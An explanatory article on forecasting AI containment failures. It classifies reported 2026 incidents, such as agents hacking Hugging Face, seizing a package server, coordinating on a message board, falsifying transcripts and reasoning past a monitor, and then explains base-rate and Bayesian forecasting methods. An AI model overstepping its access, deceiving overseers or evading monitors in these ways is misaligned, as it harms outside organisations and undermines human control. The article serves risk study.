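# Forecasting containment failures of AI systems

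## What exactly is being forecast when people ask whether an AI will escape?

Companies that build advanced AI systems contain them during testing and use with technical limits, such as an isolated machine or a blocked network connection. A forecast of containment failure estimates the probability that an AI system will act beyond those limits before a given date. Some forecasters start from a count of past incidents, some model the steps an escape would require, and some pool many people's guesses. All of them first have to define what counts as an escape, because the word can mean several different events.

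The same incident may count as an escape under one definition but not under another. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 21 July that the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, but nobody has reported that they copied themselves outside OpenAI's control. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI could still identify the model responsible and control access to it, and she called self-copying "a bigger loss of control".

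The "no" is less certain than the "yes", because the record shows only that no escaped copy of the weights has been reported. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company quarantined the main model's weights afterwards, which establishes that OpenAI has a copy but does not rule out copies elsewhere. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, could not settle the matter either, because they had agreed with OpenAI to leave the extent of the security compromise out of scope (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The essay *…but have the weights left the server?* objects that nobody had demanded proof from OpenAI that no copy was running elsewhere, though it grants that such a copy does not seem very likely.

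Both answers can be true because the parts of such a system are in different places. A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable hardware can run the model. An agent is a model plus software that lets it act in steps. The model issues a command, receives the result and issues the next command. The commands run in a sandbox, which OpenAI describes as an isolated virtual computer in the cloud. The weights normally stay on other servers, and only commands and results travel between the two. So an agent can get deep into a stranger's network without its weights moving.

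An evaluation run is one agent's complete attempt at one test task. The test in July was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Wijk and colleagues put the number of agents on ExploitGym that week at tens of thousands or more; about 1,200 of them found a way to message one another, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Anyone counting containment failures has to decide whether to count this as one failure or 700.

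### Five kinds of event

People who speak of an AI escaping may mean any of these:

1. Sandbox exit. The system leaves its sandbox but stays on the developer's own network. On 9 July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine on which its sandbox ran.
2. Unauthorised internet access. The system reaches the open internet although its developer meant to keep it off. Nolan recounts how an early version of Anthropic's model Mythos, on instructions to try to break out, got online and emailed a researcher.
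3. Third-party intrusion. The system enters the computers or accounts of some outside person or organisation without authorisation, as happened to Hugging Face.
4. Self-exfiltration. The system copies its own weights to a computer that its developer does not control. The nearest case in Nolan's article is a staged one: in a test by Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, the model Claude 3 Opus copied what it treated as its own weights to a separate server and then lied about it.
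5. Autonomous replication. The system sets up running copies of itself without continued human control, and keeps going where nobody can shut it off.

The list runs roughly from mild to grave, but a system doesn't have to go through every step. The probabilities therefore need not fall from top to bottom, and a low estimate for sandbox exit doesn't limit the estimates for the rest. Still, the order often holds. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, report that one of the models in the July attack had got out of its sandboxes in other tests without entering any other company's systems.

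But the steps can happen out of order or be skipped. According to OpenAI's report, agents were on the public internet on 8 July, a day before the first agent took over its sandbox's host machine. Earlier, on 13 May, an agent with permission to go online used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file it needed. If using the credential counts as unauthorised entry, this was a third-party intrusion without a sandbox exit. It was not a containment failure either, because OpenAI had deliberately given the agent internet access.

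The chance of a third-party intrusion is the chance of an intrusion that follows a sandbox exit plus the chance of one that does not. A forecaster who studies only sandbox strength estimates the first term and leaves out intrusions by agents that have internet access as part of their job.

The more serious categories on the list also have gaps. Some developers publish their models' weights, and a model released this way could replicate without exfiltrating itself. A company can also lose control of a system whose weights never leave the company's servers. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, worries about a "rogue deployment", in which agents run covertly on the AI company's own hardware and tamper with the monitoring meant to detect them. In August 2026, she thought frontier agents would probably be capable of this within six months. Her scenario is a sandbox exit by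 location, but its consequences are closer to those of autonomous replication, and a question about stolen or copied weights would not cover it.

### Escapes, open doors, thefts and misuse

Strictly speaking, an escape is a containment failure in which the system gets past a barrier that was in place. If a technician forgets to block a connection and the agent uses it, containment has failed but the agent has not escaped. The two look alike from outside. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Anthropic went through 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its model Claude reached the open internet from an evaluation partner's environment and then got into outside production systems. Those were escapes if the partner had a working block on the internet, but not if somebody had left the connection open by mistake.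 Someone who wants to know how good models are at defeating barriers should count only escapes, whereas someone who wants to know how often outsiders suffer a break-in should count both kinds of failure, because the victim is no better off when the connection was left open.

Stealing a model's weights differs from self-exfiltration. Both put a copy beyond the developer's control, but in a theft people take the weights and the model does nothing. A forecast of theft therefore depends on the skill and motives of spies and criminals, while a forecast of self-exfiltration depends on what models do when nobody has told them to leave.

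Misuse by a human operator is harder to distinguish from an escape, because the AI system may carry out every step of a break-in after a human decides to begin it. The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* describes how the account of the July incident changed. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an attacker had used an AI agent to breach its systems, and on 21 July it emerged that there was no human attacker. Until then the best public account was misuse, so a question that closed on 18 July would probably have settled as "no".

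None of these definitions depends on the system's motive, which experts disagree about. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, denied that the agent had gone rogue, saying that it had a task and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended. Both could still agree that containment failed, because the test is where the system acted. Instructions matter if the question is limited to unprompted behaviour. Such a question would exclude Mythos, which got out after testers told it to try, even though that is an escape in the strict sense.

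### The parts of a forecasting question

A forecasting question defines one such event precisely enough that a stranger could later answer yes or no. It must specify the event, the period in which it must occur, the source of evidence, and the resolver, meaning the person, panel or voting system that applies the rules.

*AI Warning Signs*, a question on the play-money market Manifold about autonomous replication, specifies an event, a time window, a source and a resolver. The event is that an AI system built on a large language model, or a similar general-purpose model, replicates itself onto 50 or more devices without relying on continued human control. The window closes at the start of 2030. The source is "credible sources", which the question doesn't name. The market settles the same way as a twin question on the site Metaculus, so whoever resolves the Metaculus question determines the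 outcome of both.

Each part of the question can cause a different problem. An incident can resemble the event without matching it. In July, OpenAI's agents executed commands on 41 of Hugging Face's server workers, but they did not run a copy of the model there, so the incident was not as close to the 50-device event as it sounds. The window can leave it unclear whether the event or the news of it must come before the deadline. Another Manifold question, *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*, covers third-party intrusion before 2033. The words "be reported" make disclosure part of the event, so an intrusion that stays secret does not count.

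The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public incident register that could be used to resolve such forecasts. Its entry on the July case is titled *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*. The summary and the reasons for the classification are both tagged "AI generated", and a notice on the page warns readers not to report the contents as the OECD's official view. Anyone who uses such a register as the source therefore leaves part of the judgement to a language model.

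### From a price to a probability, and from a probability to a score

Metaculus is a forecasting platform where people enter probabilities and the site combines them into one figure. Prediction markets get theirs from trading, with real money on Polymarket and Kalshi and play money on Manifold. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and it sells for 30 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 40% expects to get back 40 cents for every 30 she spends, so she buys and pushes the price up, while a trader who puts it at 20% sells and pushes it down. The price settles where the two sides balance, so people read 30 cents as a 30% probability.

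A contract's price only approximates the probability of the event, because money held in the contract could have earned interest elsewhere. At 4% a year, a dollar certain to arrive in four years is worth about 85 cents today. Unless the exchange pays interest on the stake, a contract on an event that everybody considers certain can therefore trade well below its one-dollar payout. This discount matters for questions about AI systems with windows that run to 2030 or beyond.

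After a yes-or-no question closes, the forecast usually gets a Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, the American meteorologist who proposed it in 1950 to check weather forecasts. In its common form, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where yes is 1 and no is 0. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. One copy of the *AI Warning Signs* market shows a price of 82%. That forecast will score (0.82 − 1)², or about 0.03, if an AI system replicates as described before 2030, and 0.82², or about 0.67, if none does.

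The score squares the forecast error so that a forecaster gains nothing on average by exaggerating or playing safe. If p is the true chance of the event and f is the forecast, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which equals (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can influence only (f − p)², which is zero when she states exactly what she believes and her belief is right.

For rare events, the same formula penalizes even large relative errors only slightly. Suppose the true chance of a self-exfiltration in some year is 3% and a forecaster says 1%. She is wrong by a factor of three, but her expected penalty for the error is only 0.02², or 0.0004. Scores vary so much more than this by chance that it would take over a thousand independent questions of this kind before her average score differed by two standard errors from that of someone who always said 3%.

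## Which containment failures are on record, and out of how many runs?

Calculating a base rate of containment failures requires the number of failures and the number of runs that could have produced one. Developers, investigators and journalists have disclosed several failures since July 2026, but only two published sets of figures include a usable number of runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 runs. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) states in its *Incident Report* that it ran one hacking challenge 122 times, and that an agent took unsanctioned action on the internet in 10 of those runs.

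The table lists cases from 2026 that have enough public detail to classify, in rough order of occurrence. As numbered earlier, kind 1 is a sandbox exit, kind 2 is unauthorised internet access, and kind 3 is a third-party intrusion. Nobody has reported a case of kind 4 or 5. A barrier is "broken" if the system escaped and "missing" if someone left an opening by mistake.

| Case | Occurred | Disclosed | Developer | Kind | Barrier | Exposure |
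|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 in an Irregular test | January | September | Anthropic | 2, 3 | missing | one run, total unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview, told to break out | spring | by July | Anthropic | 2 | broken | unknown |
| Three Claude incidents in Irregular tests | from April | 30 July | Anthropic | 2, 3 | missing | 6 of 141,006 runs |
| Gemini in Irregular tests, three companies | May | 18 September | Google | 3 | unclear | unknown |
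| Internet access during training | May | August | OpenAI | 2 | broken | unknown |
| Posts on a German wiki | from May | 4 September | OpenAI | 2 | unclear | unknown |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September | OpenAI | 3 | unclear | unknown |
| Takeover of a package server | 26 June to 4 July | August | OpenAI | 1 | broken | unknown |
| Public GitHub post by a long-running model | unknown | July, probably | OpenAI | 2 | broken | unknown |
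| Hugging Face | 8 to 13 July | 21 July | OpenAI | 1, 2, 3 | broken | about 700 of tens of thousands of agents |
| OpenAI's own infrastructure | 19 July | August | OpenAI | 1 | broken | unknown |
| AISI hacking challenge | 25 to 28 July | 4 August | Anthropic, OpenAI | 3, mostly attempts | open on purpose | 10 of 122 runs |
| OpenAI model in an Irregular test | unknown | 4 August | OpenAI | 2, 3 | missing | unknown |
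| Muse in an Irregular test | unknown | 5 August | Meta | 2, 3 | missing | unknown |
| Probing of Epoch AI's website | 20 October | 16 November | Google, according to the tester | 3, attempted | open at first | about 40 agents |

Every case in which a barrier was certainly missing comes from tests built by Irregular, a company that measures the hacking ability of AI models for their developers. The cases in which a system certainly broke a barrier all come from OpenAI's own systems, except for the prompted Mythos test that Nolan recounts. A forecaster estimating the rate of unprompted escapes must therefore rely almost entirely on OpenAI's models running on OpenAI's infrastructure.

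### Escapes from OpenAI's research systems

The Hugging Face intrusion followed two months of smaller failures on the same systems. Agents in OpenAI's training and test runs got their software from an internal package server, and OpenAI intended many of these agents to have no internet access. In one early attempt, which OpenAI dates to 8 May, an agent tried to use the package server to reach online files it needed for a spreadsheet task, but failed. On 26 May other agents succeeded. OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team saw disallowed internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related incident in July did not know that the agents had a message board.

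On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym took administrator control of the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents kept using their access until 4 July, when their traffic brought the server down. OpenAI then took it offline, closed the routes it knew of and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet, and from 11 to 13 July they were breaking into Hugging Face.

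These failures were connected. The research model behind most of the July attack had trained during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access existed. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model came across key material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control. Treating the May, June and July entries as independent would lead a forecaster to overestimate how often such a series starts and underestimate how easily one failure leads to the next.

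The number of victims is also open to interpretation. Besides breaking into Hugging Face, the agents used a customer's account on a second service and took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left reachable without a login. Counting by victim gives three intrusions for the week.

Tens of thousands of agents were launched, so the 700 were 3.5% of the total if there were 20,000 and 1.4% if there were 50,000. But Wijk and colleagues found that of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, over 90% quickly joined in. Whether an agent took part depended largely on whether it had found the board. The share of launched agents that took part therefore measures how far one failure spread and is a poor guide to how often such failures begin.

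On 20 July, the day before it announced its part in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI wrote that it had also seen other attempts by powerful models to break out of sandboxes when told to run for a long time (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Enterprise DNA, a business site, recounts what appears to be one of these cases. A model told to post its results on Slack, an office chat system, found a flaw in its sandbox in under an hour. It then posted publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site, because its task files pointed there. OpenAI paused the model's deployment. This account is second-hand and doesn't give the date of the escape or the number of runs.

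Outsiders uncovered some of the remaining OpenAI cases. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), and OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites. The researchers had no tip and, according to TNW, found two months of activity while searching the open web for signs of unauthorised agents. Six groups of investigators then found more than 10 other websites where OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages during a test, according to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*. OpenAI had restricted those agents from posting on the web, but this was a containment failure only if the restriction was a technical block rather than an instruction the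 agents disobeyed.

Incidents involving government websites are similarly hard to classify. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes the Australian prime minister's statement that an OpenAI agent infiltrated a public portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June. The portal held aggregate health spending figures, and the government said that nobody's personal information had been accessed. OpenAI admitted that its models had taken actions it did not intend. The incident counts as a third-party intrusion, but it is unclear whether the agent had permission to be online.

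Other government cases are too uncertain to include in the table. OpenAI found that its agents had read public material from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways, but found no evidence of a compromise. Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported failed attempts to hack a US Education Department site and Library and Archives Canada. It could not confidently link the Canadian attempts to OpenAI.

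### The tests that Irregular built

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and had found all three incidents by the next day. In each, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. The test machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, but Claude was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access.

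In one exercise the made-up target company shared its name with a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third, an internal research model could not reach its assigned target. It scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

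The fourth incident came to light while Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR to investigate. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during another of Irregular's exercises. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* adds that the model read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort the task failed. Anthropic explained in September that the July search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. This incident is therefore outside the 141,006 runs, and adding it to the count without adding the missed runs to the total would give a misleading rate of "four in 141,006".

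Models from other developers had similar accidents in Irregular's tests. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that one of its models had attacked a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target, the same coincidence that misled Opus 4.7. OpenAI (2026) blamed a misconfiguration and called the weakness its model exploited basic. Meta disclosed on 5 August that a model had got online and hacked another company. An Irregular spokesperson told Associated Press that the cause was the test-environment problem Anthropic had already disclosed. Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository.

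That makes nine incidents if each of Google's victims counts separately, but they are far from independent. TNW argues in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that Anthropic's four are part of a problem in the evaluation supply chain, since the same vendor built all the tests. The argument also applies to at least the OpenAI and Meta cases. Repairs by one vendor could prevent further incidents of this kind, so a forecaster should hesitate to predict nine more for the following year.

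### Runs with the internet switched on

AISI's challenge differed in that the testers deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could fetch tools. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents built on seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI also turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and stressed that no agent had escaped its sandbox. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) draws the same distinction, noting that Anthropic's own incidents involved accidental internet access, whereas AISI had granted access on purpose. The 8% that follows from AISI's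 figures therefore measures how often agents with permission to be online took unsanctioned actions there, which isn't strictly a rate of containment failure.

The agents in an October case could also reach the internet from the start. Trajectory Labs, a research company, told them to find official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 of the agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that owns the relevant benchmark. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, which relays a report by BleepingComputer, the researchers then moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, but some agents recognised the substitution and reconnected to the real server. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

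Two other disclosures from the autumn are not in the table. On 9 October Anthropic reported that in July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model was using the web as its testers intended, so no limit on its access had failed. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, as Hindustan Times noted, so nothing left the computer.

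### Why one rate is 2 in 100,000 and the other 8 in 100

Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs are a rate of 2.1 per 100,000. Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, nearly 4,000 times as high. Part of the gap exists because the first figure counts incidents and the second counts runs. Anthropic's three incidents occurred across six runs, and counting those runs instead gives 4.3 per 100,000 and reduces the ratio to about 1,900.

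The two organisations also counted different things. Anthropic looked for unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action aimed at the outside world, including failed attempts. In one of the two actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. OpenAI says there is no evidence that any outside system used the server. That action would not have counted under Anthropic's rule, and perhaps few of the other 18 would have, since AISI describes the most serious attempts as unsuccessful.

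Differences in test conditions make the figures even less comparable. All 122 of AISI's runs had internet access. Anthropic's 141,006 runs are those in which Claude could have obtained it, and it is unknown how many were actually online. BTW Media objects to calculating a general failure rate from Anthropic's figure, because the runs differ in model, benchmark, configuration and date.

Task difficulty also affects the failure rate. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. Similarly, Fortune (2026) reported from OpenAI's data that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board came from the hardest 22%. If both shares refer to the same set of tasks, a hard task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as an easier one. A developer that ran mostly easy tests could have a low failure rate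 for that reason alone.

The way the runs were chosen also biases the failure rate upward. AISI's security team noticed suspicious traffic, traced it to one evaluation and counted the runs in that evaluation, so the rate comes from an evaluation selected because something had gone wrong there. Anthropic's review avoided this bias, because another company's incident prompted it and it covered runs in which nobody had suspected a problem.

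AISI's ten runs also shared some causes, so they provide less independent evidence than ten out of 122 suggests. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one copy of Mythos 5.

Anthropic's denominator changed within weeks. After finding the January incident, the company searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and subordinate agents' logs as well as hacking tests. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The rates below all come from counts that Anthropic and AISI published.

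| Count | Out of | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 runs with unsanctioned actions | 122 AISI runs | 8,200 |
| 6 runs with intrusions | 141,006 Anthropic test runs | 4.3 |
| 3 incidents | the same 141,006 runs | 2.1 |
| 7 runs with intrusions | 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access | 0.08 |
| 7 runs with intrusions | 481 million transcripts | 0.0015 |

The rates are all calculated correctly, but the lowest would badly mislead someone forecasting next month's hacking tests, because most of the 481 million transcripts offered little opportunity for an intrusion. Runs also vary in length. The seven runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, which allows far more time for something to go wrong than a task that ends in minutes. Agent-hours would be a better measure of exposure, but neither organisation has published them.

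### Model behaviour or poor test set-up?

Anthropic has argued both sides of this question. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It had told Claude in the prompt that there was no internet access, and the exercise deliberately instructed the models to attack, so they had some reason to treat the systems they found as part of the exercise. The company was also encouraged that the research model stopped when it identified its target as real.

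In September Anthropic withdrew much of this, admitting that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It had since restarted runs from partway through and edited the evidence the model saw. When there were clearer signs that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking at about the same rate, stopping only when the proof was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the earlier part of the run were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because it carried on in most reruns.

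One of these experiments, however, suggests that a better prompt might have prevented the failure in some of those four runs. Opus 4.7 identified the company it was attacking as real but treated it as a permitted target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Critics of the industry attribute many of the incidents to security lapses by the companies, the Associated Press reported. After OpenAI and its outside investigators published their findings in August, many commentators asked why OpenAI did not have better security and monitoring, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic still believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. AISI concedes that its design choices and configurations enabled the behaviour to some degree.

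But poor set-up does not explain everything the agents did. In some of AISI's runs, the agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacking Hugging Face realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joined anyway. Training may have encouraged this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found some models had received rewards after exploiting flaws in their training environment.

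AISI's figures also allow a rough comparison between models in the same evaluation. One of the ten runs with an unsanctioned action involved GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine involved Mythos 5. The rates were 21% for Mythos 5 (9 of 43 runs) and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (1 of 35). The five other models took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs. The agents borrowed from one another, and the faulty prompts may not have been spread evenly across the models, but such different rates are hard to explain by the set-up alone, without some difference in the models' behaviour.

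The probability of an intrusion of this sort is the chance that a path is open multiplied by the chance that the model uses an open path. Misconfiguration gave Claude a path, and the later experiments give good reason to blame the models for what they did next. The two factors can change separately. Irregular can lower the first in a week by repairing its test environment, but the second depends on which model is running. In simulated replays, Anthropic's newer models took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

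### What the record lacks

The most basic missing figure is the total number of runs. According to AiNews, a monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions by OpenAI's agents over about five months and raised roughly 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. But those alerts were not containment failures, and the escapes of May to July occurred in training and evaluation runs, not internal coding sessions. Without a count of training and evaluation runs, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether its many entries in the table reflect weaker barriers, more persistent models or simply more runs.

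Some failures go unnoticed. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected the intrusion, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident. Transcripts are also an imperfect record. Wijk and colleagues estimated that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they caught its other main incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

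California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports his claim that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. According to Inc. Russia, the suit also alleges that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations of intrusions by its agents and that most of these cases had not been public. OpenAI denies that it has systematically neglected safety. No court has tested the figure of 80, but if it is roughly right, the table contains only about a tenth of OpenAI's cases.

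Longer lists of incidents don't necessarily help, because they may count things other than containment failures. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, or about 340 in all, but loss of control is a much wider category than containment failure. On 16 September OpenAI released six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to the full headline of Forlini (2026), *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, one of them concerned an agent removing an "obligation to be subservient", which need not involve leaving a computing environment. A forecaster would have to check each of these cases before adding it to a count of containment failures.

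The record is thinnest for the period before developers began looking for incidents. Researchers working on Alibaba's ROME model noted in December 2025 that it had attempted to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation and to make hidden outside connections. Anthropic has run hacking evaluations since February 2025, but its earliest known incident dates from January 2026. The models of 2025 may have been too weak to cause incidents, or the relevant runs may not have been online. The search of 481 million transcripts makes it less likely that Anthropic has many incidents still to be found. OpenAI's review of its agents' internet use was still under way in late September. Nearly all the disclosures in the table date from the four months after 20 July 2026, but the events go back to January, so the apparent surge that summer partly reflects when companies began to check.

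## How does a count of past failures become a probability for a fixed period?

To turn a count of past failures into a probability, a forecaster first estimates a rate, such as two failures a year, and then calculates the probability of at least one failure in the period at that rate. The second step needs only one formula, so it is easier to begin there.

### From a rate to a probability

Let λ (lambda) be the hazard rate in failures per year and t the length of the window in years. Cut the window into n equal slices, each so short that it can hold at most one failure. The chance of a failure in one slice is λt/n, so the chance that the slice stays quiet is 1 − λt/n. If the slices are independent, the chance that all n stay quiet is (1 − λt/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

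P = 1 − e^(−λt)

If failures average one a year, the chance of at least one in the next year is 63%, not 100%, because years with several failures are balanced by years with none. In the long run, 37% of years have no failure, 37% have exactly one, 18% have two and 8% have three or more.

At low rates, the probability of at least one failure in a year almost equals the expected number of failures. For example, a rate of 0.05 failures a year gives a probability of 4.9%. At higher rates, the probability is well below the expected number, and a rate of three failures a year gives 95%. Doubling the period also less than doubles the probability. At one failure a year, the probability rises from 63% over one year to 86% over two.

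People often neglect the length of the window. In studies by the psychologist Barbara Mellers, ordinary forecasters put the chance that the Assad regime in Syria would fall at 40% within three months and 41% within six. At a constant rate, 40% for three months implies 64% for six. Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, said 15% and 24%. Their six-month estimate was much closer to the 28% that a constant rate implies.

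Statisticians call events that follow this formula a Poisson process. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) proposes the same formula for the chance that an organisation suffers at least one serious cyber incident within a given period. Its rate covers only attacks that cause a loss above some threshold, a small part of all attempts to exploit a flaw. Likewise, a rate of sandbox exits gives only the probability of a sandbox exit.

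The formula is exact only if the rate stays constant, one failure doesn't change the chance of another, and failures come one at a time. AI systems violate all three conditions to some degree, but there is a correction for each violation.

### When nothing has happened yet

The obvious estimate of λ is the number of failures, k, divided by the years of observation, T. For an event that has never happened, this gives a rate and a probability of zero, whether the record covers three years or three days.

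When no failures have occurred, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If the rate is λ per year, the chance of T years without a failure is e^(−λT), which drops to 5% when λT is about 3. If the rate were above 3/T, the chance of at least one failure in that time would therefore have been more than 95%. Three years without a failure rule out rates above one a year at 95% confidence, but the annual probability of a failure could still be as high as 63%, or 1 − e^(−1).

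The same rule applies to runs. Five of the models in AISI's hacking challenge took no unsanctioned action in their combined 44 runs, so the upper limit on their failure rate is 3/44, or about 7% per run. GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned action in one of its 35 runs. At a rate of 1/35, there would be no failures in 44 runs about 28% of the time, so the five models' record is only weak evidence that they are safer than Sol.

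Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, produces a forecast rather than an upper limit. After k events in n trials, the probability of an event in the next trial is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The rule assumes that, before seeing any data, every probability per trial from 0 to 1 is equally likely. In effect, it adds one imaginary trial with an event and one without. If three years with no failure count as three trials, the probability of a failure in the next year is 1/5, or 20%.

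But the answer changes if the forecaster counts months. Three quiet years are 36 quiet months, so the chance that the next month is quiet too is 37/38. If it is, the chance for the following month is 38/39, and so on. Multiplying the twelve fractions from 37/38 to 48/49 gives a 37/49 chance of a quiet year, and so a 24.5% chance of a failure during the year. Counting days gives 25%.

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) traces the discrepancy to what the forecaster assumed before she had any data. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of an event. If each trial is a year, the chance of an event in the first year is 50%. If each trial is a month, the chance of at least one event in the first twelve months is 92%. The forecaster who counts months therefore starts with a much higher estimate, and three years without an event don't fully remove the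 difference. The gap grows when the forecast period is as long as the period observed. In the paper's example, two seismologists have watched a region for a decade without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade, while the other counts years and gets 48%.

### The Jeffreys calculation

Putting the starting assumption on the rate itself removes the need for trials. This assumption, called a prior, is a set of weights that express how plausible each rate is before the data come in. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a general recipe for choosing a prior in the 1940s. For a Poisson rate, it gives each λ a weight proportional to 1/√λ.

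If the true rate is λ, the probability of seeing k events in T years is proportional to λ^k × e^(−λT). Multiplying by the prior gives the updated weight of each rate, λ^(k−0.5) × e^(−λT). At any given rate, the chance that the next t years stay quiet is e^(−λt). Averaging that chance over all rates, with the updated weights, gives

P(no event) = ∫ λ^(k−0.5) e^(−λ(T+t)) dλ ÷ ∫ λ^(k−0.5) e^(−λT) dλ

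where both integrals run from zero to infinity. The lower one equals a constant divided by T^(k+0.5), and the upper one equals the same constant divided by (T + t)^(k+0.5). The constants cancel, so the chance of at least one event is

P = 1 − (T/(T + t))^(k+0.5)

For three years without a failure and a forecast window of one year, this probability is 1 − √0.75, or about 13%. It depends only on the ratio of the window to the observed period, so it is the same whether both are measured in years, months or days.

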